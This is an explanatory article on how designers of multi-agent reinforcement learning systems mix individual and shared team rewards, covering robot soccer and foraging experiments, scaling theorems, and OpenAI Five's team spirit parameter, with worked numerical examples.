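# Mixing individual and team reward in agents trained to play team games

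## Rewards, credit and team games

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error, using a numerical reward instead of instructions. When several such programs play on the same team, their designers have to choose whether to reward each program for its own results, the team's results, or a blend of the two. If they choose poorly, the programs may learn to pursue their own results at the team's expense, or may never learn which of their actions helped.

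Much of the best-known work uses three games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, in which teams of five players with different abilities try to destroy a building in the enemy's base while defending their own. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses Capture the Flag, in which a team wins by taking the opponents' flag more often in five minutes than the opponents take theirs. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), also from DeepMind, uses simulated two-a-side football, in which the first goal wins and a match lasts at most 45 seconds.

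### How the agents learn

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which an agent (the program that learns) observes its environment and picks an action using its policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The environment changes in response, a reward function assigns the action a number, and the loop repeats. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. In game-playing systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make actions followed by high reward more likely.

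Designers usually make distant rewards count for less. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 all future rewards matter equally (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

A game-playing agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it plays against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games, but warns that it can settle on suboptimal strategies and needs a great deal of computing.

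Agents learn slowly from a reward for winning alone because it comes so rarely. A match of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions per player but only one result. Designers therefore add a shaped reward, which is extra, frequent reward for intermediate events such as collecting gold or running towards the ball. Shaped rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a destination but learned to ride in circles because it earned a little reward for every moment it stayed upright.

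Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add reward for a single agent without changing its best policy. The designer gives every situation a value Φ and rewards only changes in that value, so moving from situation s to situation s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, an agent that returns to where it started gets no net added reward, because its gains and losses cancel. Designers of complicated games often use looser bonuses that lack this guarantee.

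That leaves the problem of how much weight to give each bonus. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, can search for the weights automatically. It trains many agents at once, and from time to time a weak agent copies the network and settings of a stronger one, then changes the settings slightly at random. If the settings include the weights on different events, the population gradually evolves an internal reward for each agent to learn from. The agents' strength can be judged by a different measure, such as whether they win matches.

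Researchers compare the strength of agents with rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, and TrueSkill. These turn match results into a number for each player, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. On the TrueSkill scale that Berner and colleagues used, an agent acting at random scored 0, a hand-written program able to beat beginners scored about 105, and a lead of 10 points meant winning roughly 85% of games. A single number misleads when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues note that a player who always chooses rock earns a high Elo score if enough of the other entrants choose scissors.

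### Individual, shared and mixed reward

A lone agent has to work out which of its past actions produced a reward, and an agent in a team also has to work out whether its own actions contributed at all. Both problems are called credit assignment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that the second is especially hard when players see only part of the field, because they have little reliable information about what their teammates did.

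Under individual reward, an agent receives reward only for events that it caused or suffered itself, such as scoring a goal or losing a life. Under team reward, every member receives the same amount, whoever caused the event. According to Devlin and colleagues, the usual complaints are that individual reward often encourages "selfish" behaviour, with agents working at cross-purposes, and that team reward makes an agent's own contribution hard to distinguish from the noise of everyone else's.

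A mixed reward combines them. If r_i is what player i earned itself, and r̄ is the average of what all n members of the team earned, then player i learns from

$$R_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r$$

where w is the mixing weight. At w = 0 the reward is fully individual and at w = 1 it is fully shared. OpenAI Five used this form and called its mixing weight team spirit.

The formula redistributes reward without changing the total. When a player earns 1 point, it keeps (1 − w) + w/n of the point and each teammate gets w/n. In a team of five with w = 0.5, the player who earned the point keeps 0.6 and each of the other four gets 0.1, so a player still receives six times as much for its own success as for a teammate's. Designers have tended to give every agent the same weight, a practice that McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) questioned in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement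 Learning*.

The team reward need not be an average of the individual rewards. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same weighted sum to a team of three language models. Each model gets its individual reward for matching the majority label of one group of human annotators, and all three get the team reward when their majority vote matches that of all the annotators. The distinction hardly matters in football, where the team's goals are the sum of the players' goals, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. *s$^3$* (2026) describes teams of language models that share one reward if at least one member finds the right answer, with a deduction of up to a quarter for the text they generate. The paper rejects averaging over the members because that would reward each model for being right itself, and the models would then tend to work alone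 first and argue afterwards.

### A worked example with two players

In a hypothetical game of two-a-side football, player A has the ball, and a goal earns 1 point for the player who scores it. If A shoots, A scores 20% of the time. If A passes to a teammate, B, then B scores 50% of the time, counting failed passes as misses.

With individual reward, shooting is worth 0.2 points to A on average and passing is worth nothing, because the point goes to B. A learns to shoot, and the team scores from one attack in five when it could have scored from one in two. With fully shared reward, any goal gives each player half a point. Shooting is now worth 0.1 to A and passing 0.25, so A learns to pass. If the shared reward has weight w and the individual reward has weight 1 − w, shooting is worth 0.2 − 0.1w and passing 0.25w, so passing is better when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

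Sharing rewards also has a drawback. Suppose A attacks alone and scores from 30% of attacks while B stands still. Each goal gives both players half a point, so B earns as much for standing still as A does for scoring, and the reward doesn't show which of them produced the goal. Now suppose B sometimes joins in, and when it does, B scores from a further 5% of attacks. The team does better, but B's average reward rises only from 0.15 to 0.175, while its reward in any one attack depends mostly on whether A scores.

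Averages over many attacks would eventually reveal the difference. A rough measure of how long this takes is the number of attacks of each kind needed before the gap between the two averages is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. B needs 700 under shared reward and 76 under individual reward, where standing still earns exactly zero and all of B's points come from its own actions. By the same calculation, A needs fewer attacks under shared reward than under individual reward to distinguish the value of shooting from that of passing.

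| Mixing weight w | A's average reward for shooting | A's average reward for passing | Attacks of each kind before A can tell that passing is better | Attacks of each kind before B can tell that joining in is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | never: A learns to shoot | 76 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.15 | about 4,000 | about 180 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.20 | about 60 | about 340 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | about 18 | 700 |

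No weight in the table is best for both players. A designer might therefore start with a low weight, so that B learns to take part, and gradually raise it so that A learns to pass. Changing a setting gradually like this is called annealing. The numbers are made up, and real learning algorithms do not run this kind of test. The sums also make the problem easier than it is in training, because they hold the other player's behaviour fixed when in training A is changing too. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) point out in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent may also receive "spurious" reward from things its teammates did out of its sight.

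Sunehag and colleagues call the idle player's condition the lazy agent problem; it is also known as free-riding. They describe another way it can arise, in which two football players share a reward for goals and one becomes the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse for the team, so it learns to stop shooting and gets no further practice. In the invented example, B stays idle because the benefit of joining in is hard to detect, and more data would fix that. More data would not necessarily help the weaker football player, which has correctly detected the short-term effect of its shots. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) lists lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models as well.

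### The goal and the learning signal

Team reward may express what the designer wants without being the easiest reward for agents to learn from. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two roles for reward. In its evaluation role, a reward ranks policies from better to worse. In its guidance role, it steers what the agent learns to do. A designer can use the same reward function for both roles or a different one for each.

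The case for separating an agent's reward from the team's goal is based on the agent's limits. An agent that has too little computing time, or doesn't know what its teammates will do, may serve the team's goal better by following a different reward of its own. Separate rewards may also help teammates specialize in different, complementary roles.

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, had already proposed two measures of this tension. "Factoredness" is the share of cases in which a change in one agent's situation moves its own reward and the team's result in the same direction. "Learnability" compares how much an agent's reward depends on the agent itself with how much it depends on everyone else. Team reward has perfect factoredness by definition, but its learnability is generally poor and gets worse as the team grows. A reward that depends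 only on the agent's own situation has unlimited learnability, but it may encourage actions that hurt the team. Player A's selfish shot results from poor factoredness, while player B's idleness under shared reward is mostly due to poor learnability.

All three game projects trained agents on rewards that differed from the project's goal. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy most likely to win, but trained on a shaped reward. They write that they ultimately cared about a fully shared reward, but found that less sharing early in training gave each agent a clearer signal about its own fighting skills. In Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues had each agent learn from its own internal reward while the population evolved towards winning matches. The football agents learned partly from simple individual bonuses, and there too match results determined which agents the others copied.

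The mixing weight determines who receives the reward, and designers separately choose which shaped events earn it. Agents that share all reward equally can therefore still be rewarded for things other than winning. For example, five Dota 2 players with fully shared reward still receive some for gold they collect in a match they lose. A low mixing weight also doesn't show that the designers wanted selfish players, since they may have chosen it only because agents learn faster with it.

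## Individual and shared rewards in robot teams before 2018

Before the large game-playing systems, researchers studied individual and team reward in small simulations, often with robots that chose from a handful of ready-made skills. Maja Mataric had tried combining the two kinds of reward by 1994. *Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) describes how she trained three robots to forage, or collect scattered objects and carry them home. Each robot earned reward for progress towards its own goal, for repeating what another robot was doing, and for rewards that the other robots received. The robots performed best with all three parts, and their behaviour never became stable if any was missing. Tucker Balch's own experiments compared purely individual reward with purely shared reward.

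### Roles in robot soccer

Balch studied whether mechanically identical robots would learn different jobs, and whether this depended on the reward. In his simulated four-a-side soccer, walls replaced the sidelines, each goal was as wide as the field, and a game ended when the teams had scored a combined 10 points. The learning robots always faced the same hand-coded team of three forwards and a goalkeeper.

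Each learning robot's only input was whether it was behind the ball. The robot then picked one of three skills: go to the ball, get between the ball and its own goal, or drop into the back third of the field. Three choices in each of two situations give nine possible policies. The robots used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each choice in each situation and favours the choice with the highest estimate.

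Under team reward, which Balch calls global reinforcement, every robot received 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. Under individual reward, or local reinforcement, only the robot closest to the ball received the 1 or −1. Apart from a constant factor, these match the mixing formula at w = 1 and w = 0 respectively, and Balch tested no weights in between.

To measure how different the robots had become, Balch borrowed Shannon's entropy from information theory. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sorts the robots into groups with identical policies and calculates

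$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where M is the number of groups and p_k is the share of the team in group k. Four identical robots score 0 and four different ones score 2. The hand-written team, with three robots in one group and one in another, scores 0.81.

Balch ran ten series of 100 games with each reward. The teams with team reward beat the hand-written team by an average of 6 points to 4, even counting the games they played before they had learned much, while the teams with individual reward lost by 4 to 6. All ten teams with individual reward ended up as four identical forwards, with an entropy of 0. The teams with team reward had an entropy of 1.5, and all ten divided into one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two "mid-backs" that always tried to get between the ball and their own goal.

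Robots given individual reward learned faster. After 100 games, they changed policy about 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 for robots given team reward, where some teams still had a robot switching between goalkeeper and mid-back. But individual reward gave a robot no reason to become a goalkeeper, because a goalkeeper would often be closest to the ball when the opponents scored and would never earn a positive reward.

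The result may be specific to Balch's individual reward, which penalized a robot for conceding a goal but gave no reward for preventing one. A different individual reward, with credit for saves, might have produced goalkeepers. Dropping into the back of the field was also one of the three skills the robots started with, so they only had to learn when to use it.

### Foraging gave the opposite ranking

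Balch repeated the comparison with foraging robots. Teams of one to eight simulated robots searched a field 10 metres square for 20 red and 20 blue objects, and had ten minutes to deliver as many as possible to the bin of the matching colour. Each robot had six skills to choose from and nine yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, such as whether it was holding a red object.

Individual reward credited a robot only for its own deliveries, while team reward credited every robot for any delivery. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999) adds a shaped individual reward, which also credits a robot for picking up an object and for carrying it towards a bin.

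This time individual reward worked better. With or without shaping, it produced teams about as good as the best hand-written one, while teams trained with team reward collected fewer objects. Balch also used physical robots to test policies learned from individual reward. A pair of robots delivered an average of 14.6 out of 20 objects in ten minutes, up from 0.4 before training. He did not test policies learned from team reward in this way.

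With so many possible policies, almost every robot differs slightly from every other, so nearly every team would score as maximally diverse under simple entropy. Balch therefore measured the difference between two robots as the share of situations in which they would choose different skills, weighted by how often they met each situation. He grouped robots whose difference fell below a threshold, calculated the entropy of the groups, and added up the results over all thresholds. By this measure, team reward again produced the most diverse teams at every size from two robots up. However, more diverse teams tended to perform worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance.

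In both tasks, team reward made the robots behave more differently from one another, but the reward that worked better was not the same. Balch suggests that soccer is unavoidably a team activity, whereas a single robot can forage alone, and that a team is more likely to benefit from diversity when the task needs several robots. He adds that the reasons aren't known for certain.

Another possible reason is that the individual reward matched the team's goal better in foraging than in soccer. In foraging, each delivery is credited to one robot and adds to the team's score, so a robot pursuing its own deliveries does little harm unless it gets in the way. In soccer, the individual reward left out most of the value of defending. Balch changed both the task and how well the reward matched the team's goal, so his results can't separate the two explanations.

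It is also doubtful that the varied foragers had roles in any useful sense. The soccer robots all started with the same blank estimates, so their differences must have developed during training. The foragers instead started with random policies, which made them as different as possible, and individual reward then pushed them towards the same solution. Some of the variety under team reward may have been left over from those random policies.

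Later work on swarms found more use for specialization. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* found that, on a task that pairs of agents had to solve together without communicating, teams free to specialize generally did as well as teams of identical agents, or better. Kaminka and Douchan reached a similar conclusion for foraging in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*. Balch's negative correlation therefore describes the teams he trained and doesn't establish that all foragers should behave alike.

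### How much data a larger team needs

Balch's soccer robots learned more slowly from team reward than from individual reward. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case this disadvantage grows with team size.

Their proof uses a very simple problem. Each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one of which earns it 1 and the other 0. The team reward is the average of these individual rewards. A learner that sees only the average must work out the right action for every agent. To get within 0.05 of the best possible average, it needs at least

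$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - \ln 4}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials on some version of the problem. Ignoring the logarithm, that is proportional to the number of agents.

The argument works by counting the policies a learner could end up with. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of rewards. A learner that doesn't act at random can therefore end up with at most (n + 1)^m different policies. Suppose a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any given policy will be right for about half of them, and the chance that it is right for at least 90% is no more than e^(−0.32n). The chance that at least one of the learner's possible policies is that good is at most (n + 1)^m × e^(−0.32n). This bound stays small unless m grows almost in proportion to n, so the learner must fail on some version of the problem. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument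 to learners that do act at random.

If the learner could see the individual rewards, two trials would be enough, because every agent would try each of its two actions once and keep the one that earned a reward.

Bagnell and Ng also proved a more general result for agents whose situations change over time. With individual rewards, the number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. They assume that each agent directly affects only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who the neighbours are, and that it can explore every local situation often enough. The learner uses the data to estimate how each neighbourhood behaves and what rewards it produces. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as data accumulates, so a larger team, which has more estimates that could be wrong, needs only a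 little more data for each.

The learner in the second theorem observes individual rewards but uses them to calculate the policy with the highest *team* reward. The theorem therefore shows the value of knowing which agent received which reward, but not that each agent should maximize its own reward, as it would with a mixing weight of 0.

Bagnell and Ng compared neighbourhood rewards with a network-wide reward in a simulated computer network. Agents decided which machines to reboot, and a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbour had failed. Agents that learned only from rewards in their own neighbourhood learned much faster than agents that learned from the whole network's reward. They needed about the same amount of data at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents, while the data needed with the network's reward grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But learning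 from neighbourhood rewards alone was not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network.

The lower bound is also of little use for small teams. The formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 trials for 100,000 traffic lights, one of the paper's examples, but less than one trial for a team of five. Small teams can still find team reward hard to learn from, for other reasons.

### When one player learns first

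One of those reasons is that teammates learn at different speeds. Sunehag et al. and Liu et al. both credit Matthew Hausknecht with observing that, under team reward, a player that learns early can discourage its teammate from exploring (trying actions whose value the teammate doesn't yet know).

An example is the weaker football player described earlier, which stopped shooting because its shots lowered the team's reward. Under individual reward, a player would lose no reward by spoiling a teammate's attack. The weaker player would therefore not be discouraged from shooting, but a player that had already learned to shoot would have no incentive to stay out of a teammate's way.

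Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Half Field Offense, a simulated soccer game in which attackers try to score at one end of the field. He found that even a lone attacker never learned to approach the ball if only goals earned reward. He added rewards for getting closer to the ball, kicking it, and moving it towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping.

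Hausknecht then trained pairs of attackers. When a single network controlled both, it ended up using only one. Sunehag and colleagues later found the same kind of failure in a simple experiment. Hausknecht got both attackers to take part by giving them separate networks that either had some layers in common or learned from a shared store of both players' experience. Both methods make the players more alike, so what one learns also helps the other. With shared layers, both attackers took part even though one could have scored alone against an empty goal.

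Pairs trained either way scored reasonably often against a goalkeeper, but they relied on individual attacks and never learned to pass. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement* (2019) reports cooperative play in a similar task, so agents can learn to pass.

Hausknecht compared different ways of connecting the players' networks and experience. The results are good evidence that a pair can settle into using only one player and that sharing what the players learn can prevent this, but they are weaker evidence about which reward to choose.

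### Learning from something other than the team's goal

Balch argued in 1999 that a designer should treat the reward and the measure of success separately. A robot's sensors may not reveal how well the team is doing, the reward may come too late to learn from, or the result may depend on other robots that the robot can't observe or control.

Liu, Singh, Lewis and Qin turned this into a general problem in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012). If G is the result the designer cares about, the best rewards are the ones that lead to the highest G after the agents have learned from them:

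$$(R_1^*,\dots,R_n^*) = \arg\max_{R_1,\dots,R_n} \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \text{each agent } i \text{ learns from } R_i\,\big]$$

Giving every agent G itself is one option, so the best set of rewards does at least as well as team reward, ignoring the effort of finding it. Balch judged his foraging robots by the team's total deliveries, which were higher when each robot learned only from its own deliveries. His soccer robots did better with team reward, so a designer can't assume in advance which reward will serve the goal better.

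David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed paying each agent the difference that its presence makes:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here z is what all the agents did, and z_{−i} is the same situation with agent i removed or replaced by a fixed default. Agent i's actions don't affect the second term, so it can increase its own reward only by increasing the team's. In the earlier two-player example, A would earn 1 for a pass that led to a goal, and B would earn nothing for standing still. But Sunehag and colleagues note that calculating this reward requires knowledge about the state of the whole system. In a football match, this means estimating how play would have gone without one of the players.

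## How OpenAI Five mixed individual and team reward, 2018 to 2019

OpenAI's researchers assigned points to events that are usually good or bad in Dota 2, and used a parameter called team spirit to set how much the five players on a side shared those points. They did not try to calculate how much each player had added to the team's result, as Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward requires.

Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes get stronger by collecting gold and experience, which they earn by killing enemy heroes and creeps. Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base along three paths called lanes. When an enemy creep dies, all the friendly heroes nearby gain experience, but the gold goes to the hero that landed the final blow, so teammates can compete for the same gold.

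### The rewarded events

Berner and colleagues wrote the list of rewarded events once, at the start of the project, from their knowledge of the game. "Solo" events give points only to the hero involved. "Team" events give every hero on the team the full points, wherever it is on the map.

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying the first tower in a lane | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
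| Destroying a barracks, which strengthens the team's creeps | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, plus the points for gold and experience | The hero that made the kill |

The number for a kill is negative because the gold and experience gained from the kill would otherwise earn too many points. The total for a kill is still positive. For buildings, the team earns two-thirds of the points gradually as the building loses health and the last third when it is destroyed.

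The list of rewards changed little. *Open AI 5*, a student report by Kollortz from Heidelberg University, reproduces an earlier version that is nearly identical to the final one, apart from the bonuses for final blows on creeps. Any shift in the heroes' incentives during training came mostly from other settings, including team spirit.

### From points to reward

Berner and colleagues adjusted the points in three ways before the agents learned from them. The first adjustment was for time. Heroes become much more powerful during a match, so a hero that struggles to kill one creep early on may later kill several with a single stroke. Without a correction, most of the points would come late and the agents would learn little about the opening. The researchers therefore multiplied all points, except those for winning or losing, by

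$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. The first tower in a lane is worth 2.25 points at the start, 1.35 after 10 minutes and about 0.23 after 45 minutes. The win is always worth 5. Late in a match, winning therefore outweighs almost everything else, whatever the team spirit.

The second adjustment subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. OpenAI (2018) explained in the announcement *OpenAI Five* that this stops the agents from finding situations in which both teams gain. Otherwise, both teams could learn to avoid each other and collect gold.

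The third was team spirit. If ρ_i is the number of points that hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes on its team, hero i learns from

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

where τ is the team spirit. This is the mixing formula from the first section, with τ as the mixing weight.

Suppose a hero kills a creep ten minutes into a match, when team spirit is 0.3. Berner and colleagues value such a kill at about 0.4 points in total, which the time adjustment reduces to 0.24. The hero that made the kill gets 0.182 and each of its four teammates gets 0.014, for a team total of 0.24. Each of the five enemies loses 0.048, for a total loss of 0.24.

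The subtraction takes the same amount from all five teammates, so it can come before or after the sharing without changing the result. Team spirit controlled only the sharing of Solo events. Even at a team spirit of 0, which Berner and colleagues describe as "every hero for themselves", the heroes would still have shared the points for towers and victory, and the subtraction would still have lowered all five heroes' rewards when any enemy gained reward.

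### What sharing changed for a team of five

With five heroes on a team, a hero keeps 1 − 0.8τ of each point it earns from a Solo event, and each teammate receives 0.2τ. The values in the table are illustrative and were calculated from these shares, not measured.

| Team spirit τ | Share of its own Solo points that a hero keeps | Share it gets of a teammate's Solo points | Gain from taking a 1-point kill that a teammate would otherwise take | Value of a 1-point Team event, relative to a 1-point Solo event of the hero's own |
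|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The fourth column concerns what players call stealing a kill. Suppose a hero and its teammate can both finish off the same creep, and whoever does so earns v points. The hero gets (1 − 0.8τ)v if it takes the kill and 0.2τv if it leaves the kill to its teammate, so taking it is worth an extra (1 − τ)v. At τ = 1 the hero's immediate reward is the same either way, so the better choice depends on which of the two can do more with the gold later.

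This fits the report by Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, that the bots first learned to steal kills from each other and began to cooperate when OpenAI turned up team spirit. But Gershgorn doesn't give counts of stolen kills, and writes that the setting changed within a match, whereas OpenAI changed it over the course of training.

Sharing also affects whether a hero should die to save its teammates. Counting only the 1-point penalty for dying, a hero that dies loses 1 − 0.8τ. If k teammates die instead, it loses 0.2τk. Dying for them pays when

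$$\tau > \frac{5}{4+k}$$

A hero gains reward by dying to save all four teammates only if team spirit (τ) is above 0.625. The threshold is 0.71 for saving three teammates and 0.83 for saving two. A hero never gains by dying to save just one, though at τ = 1 its reward is the same either way. At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero loses reward by dying to save any number of teammates.

Real decisions depend on more than the penalty. A hero also loses up to 2 points as its health runs down, and its death may lose or save a tower. The enemy earns points for each kill, and the zero-sum adjustment subtracts them from the hero's team, spread over all its members, at any level of team spirit. If a kill earns the enemy 0.5 points in total, the threshold for saving two teammates falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

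Raising team spirit can also make a Team event up to five times as valuable to a hero relative to its own Solo events, as the last column of the table shows. It reduces what the hero gets from its own Solo events but leaves Team events unchanged, because every hero already receives the same number of points for them and averaging makes no difference.

With no reward sharing, the first tower in a lane is worth as much to a hero as 375 gold of its own. The tower is worth about 490 gold at a team spirit of 0.3, about 1,040 at 0.8, and 1,875 at 1. For the team as a whole, it is always worth 1,875 gold, because the five heroes get 2.25 points each for the tower, or 11.25 in total, and a hero that collects 1,875 gold also earns 11.25 points. At low team spirit, a hero therefore overvalues its own gold compared with towers. As team spirit rises, a hero has more reason to join an attack on a tower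 instead of collecting gold alone, even if its choice doesn't affect how much gold its teammates collect.

Raising τ therefore gives teammates' gold and survival more weight in a hero's reward, and it also makes buildings and victory more important than gold or survival. If a team plays better or worse at a different setting, a researcher can't tell from the result alone which of these changes was responsible.

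### Why training started with little sharing

Berner and colleagues started with a low team spirit to reduce gradient variance. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the network after a batch of games. Broadly, the adjustment makes a hero's recent actions more likely if more reward followed them than expected. With team spirit at 1, a kill by one hero gives equal credit to the recent actions of all five, including any that did not contribute to the kill. The undeserved credit cancels out over enough games, but until then it adds random error to every adjustment.

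A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose the points earned by each of the five heroes vary randomly and independently, with the same standard deviation σ. The hero's own points contribute (1 − 0.8τ)σ to the variation in its reward. Each of four teammates contributes 0.2τσ, and because independent variations add up as squares, the four together contribute √4 × 0.2τσ = 0.4τσ. The noise from teammates, relative to the hero's own part of the reward, is therefore

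$$\frac{0.4\,\tau}{1-0.8\,\tau}$$

This is 0.16 at a team spirit of 0.3, 0.89 at 0.8, and 2 at full sharing.

In the same model, the amount of data a hero would need to detect the effect of one of its own actions is proportional to the total variance of the reward divided by the square of the effect. In the table, 1 is the amount a hero needs to detect a benefit to itself when it shares none of its reward.

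| Team spirit τ | Data needed to detect a benefit to the hero itself | Data needed to detect an equal benefit to one teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero can learn to land a final blow almost as fast as if it shared no reward, but it will be very slow to learn that healing a teammate is worthwhile. Raising team spirit to 0.8 makes learning to heal about 18 times faster, while learning to land final blows takes less than twice as long. Going on to full sharing slows learning to land final blows a good deal more and speeds up learning to heal comparatively little. On these assumptions, it makes sense to start with low team spirit and raise it once the heroes can fight.

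The model is crude. Heroes in the same battle tend to gain and lose together, so their points are not independent. The network also learns to predict its future reward, and training compares the actual reward with this prediction, which removes some of the noise. Averaging makes the overall variation in reward smaller under full sharing, but this doesn't help much, because a hero's own contribution shrinks even more and Berner and colleagues rescaled rewards by their standard deviation anyway.

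Lowering team spirit also does not reduce the noise from Team events. When a tower falls, every hero gets 2.25 points at any team spirit setting, whether or not it took part. OpenAI tested several values of team spirit in short training runs that covered only the early part of learning.

### How the setting changed during training

OpenAI used at least three schedules.

| Training run | Team spirit | Timing |
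|---|---|---|
| System announced in June 2018 | 0 to 1 | "Over training" |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 to 1 | Reached 1 before OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier in late November 2018 |
| Rerun, from May 2019 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Started to rise on day 13 |

The June 2018 announcement describes the system as of 6 June, before the training run that produced the final OpenAI Five began on 30 June. The widely repeated description of team spirit rising from 0 to 1 therefore applies to an earlier version. The agents that beat the world champions in April 2019 started training with team spirit at 0.3.

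Rerun was a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the championship match, using the final version of the game and the network. Its team spirit schedule is the best documented of the three. Team spirit stayed at 0.3 for 13 days, by which time Rerun had a TrueSkill rating of 210, compared with 254 for the version that beat the champions. Berner and colleagues then raised it to 0.8 over one or two days and left it there for the rest of the two-month run. They had planned to raise it to 1, but stopped training before doing so because Rerun had already overtaken OpenAI Five.

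In Rerun, the annealing was closer to a single step than a gradual increase. The agent learned to fight under one reward and then spent most of its training under another. Berner and colleagues write that the schedule was far from optimized. On the original run, they changed settings when the agent's progress plateaued, and they did not have the resources to test each change in a separate run.

OpenAI also changed the agents' horizon, which is roughly the length of game time over which future rewards still count substantially. OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 60 seconds to 840 over its training, and Rerun's rose from 180 to 360, starting a week after the change in team spirit. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a victory ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value, compared with 19% at 360 seconds and 49% at 840.

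Since winning is a team event, a longer horizon also gives the heroes more reason to work for the common result. Late in training, team spirit and the longer horizon both encouraged teamwork, so better teamwork at that stage can't be attributed to team spirit alone.

The researchers briefly tried choosing team spirit at random from four values for each training game instead, and gave the network the current value as an input. They hoped that mixing selfless and selfish games would lead the agents to try more styles of play, but soon decided it wasn't helping and stopped.

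The experiment left 128 unused numbers in the network, because OpenAI's method for modifying a partly trained network could not easily remove them. Someone later found that setting all 128 to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special. They suspected that training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often. If so, the shaped reward did not track winning closely enough to reveal a modest gain in strength, and changing team spirit would not have fixed that.

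Divine Rapier, a powerful item that heroes drop when they die and either side can pick up, caused a different problem. In Rerun, the agents' reward and rating fell as they began to use it, but the rating kept improving when OpenAI banned it. Berner and colleagues suggest that the original run avoided this problem because team spirit was already at 1 when they introduced the item. They suggest that transfers of such a valuable item may make rewards too variable to predict when team spirit is lower. They compared training with and without the item, but did not vary team spirit to test this explanation.

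### Other things that helped the heroes coordinate

Other parts of the design besides team spirit also favoured teamwork. All five heroes used copies of the same network, with identical parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each copy had its own memory of the match and an input identifying its hero, so the copies could act differently. What one hero learned was immediately available to the others, much as it was for Hausknecht's soccer players that shared layers or experience. OpenAI also notes that the system trained with copies of itself controlling every hero, so no hero had to adapt to an unfamiliar teammate.

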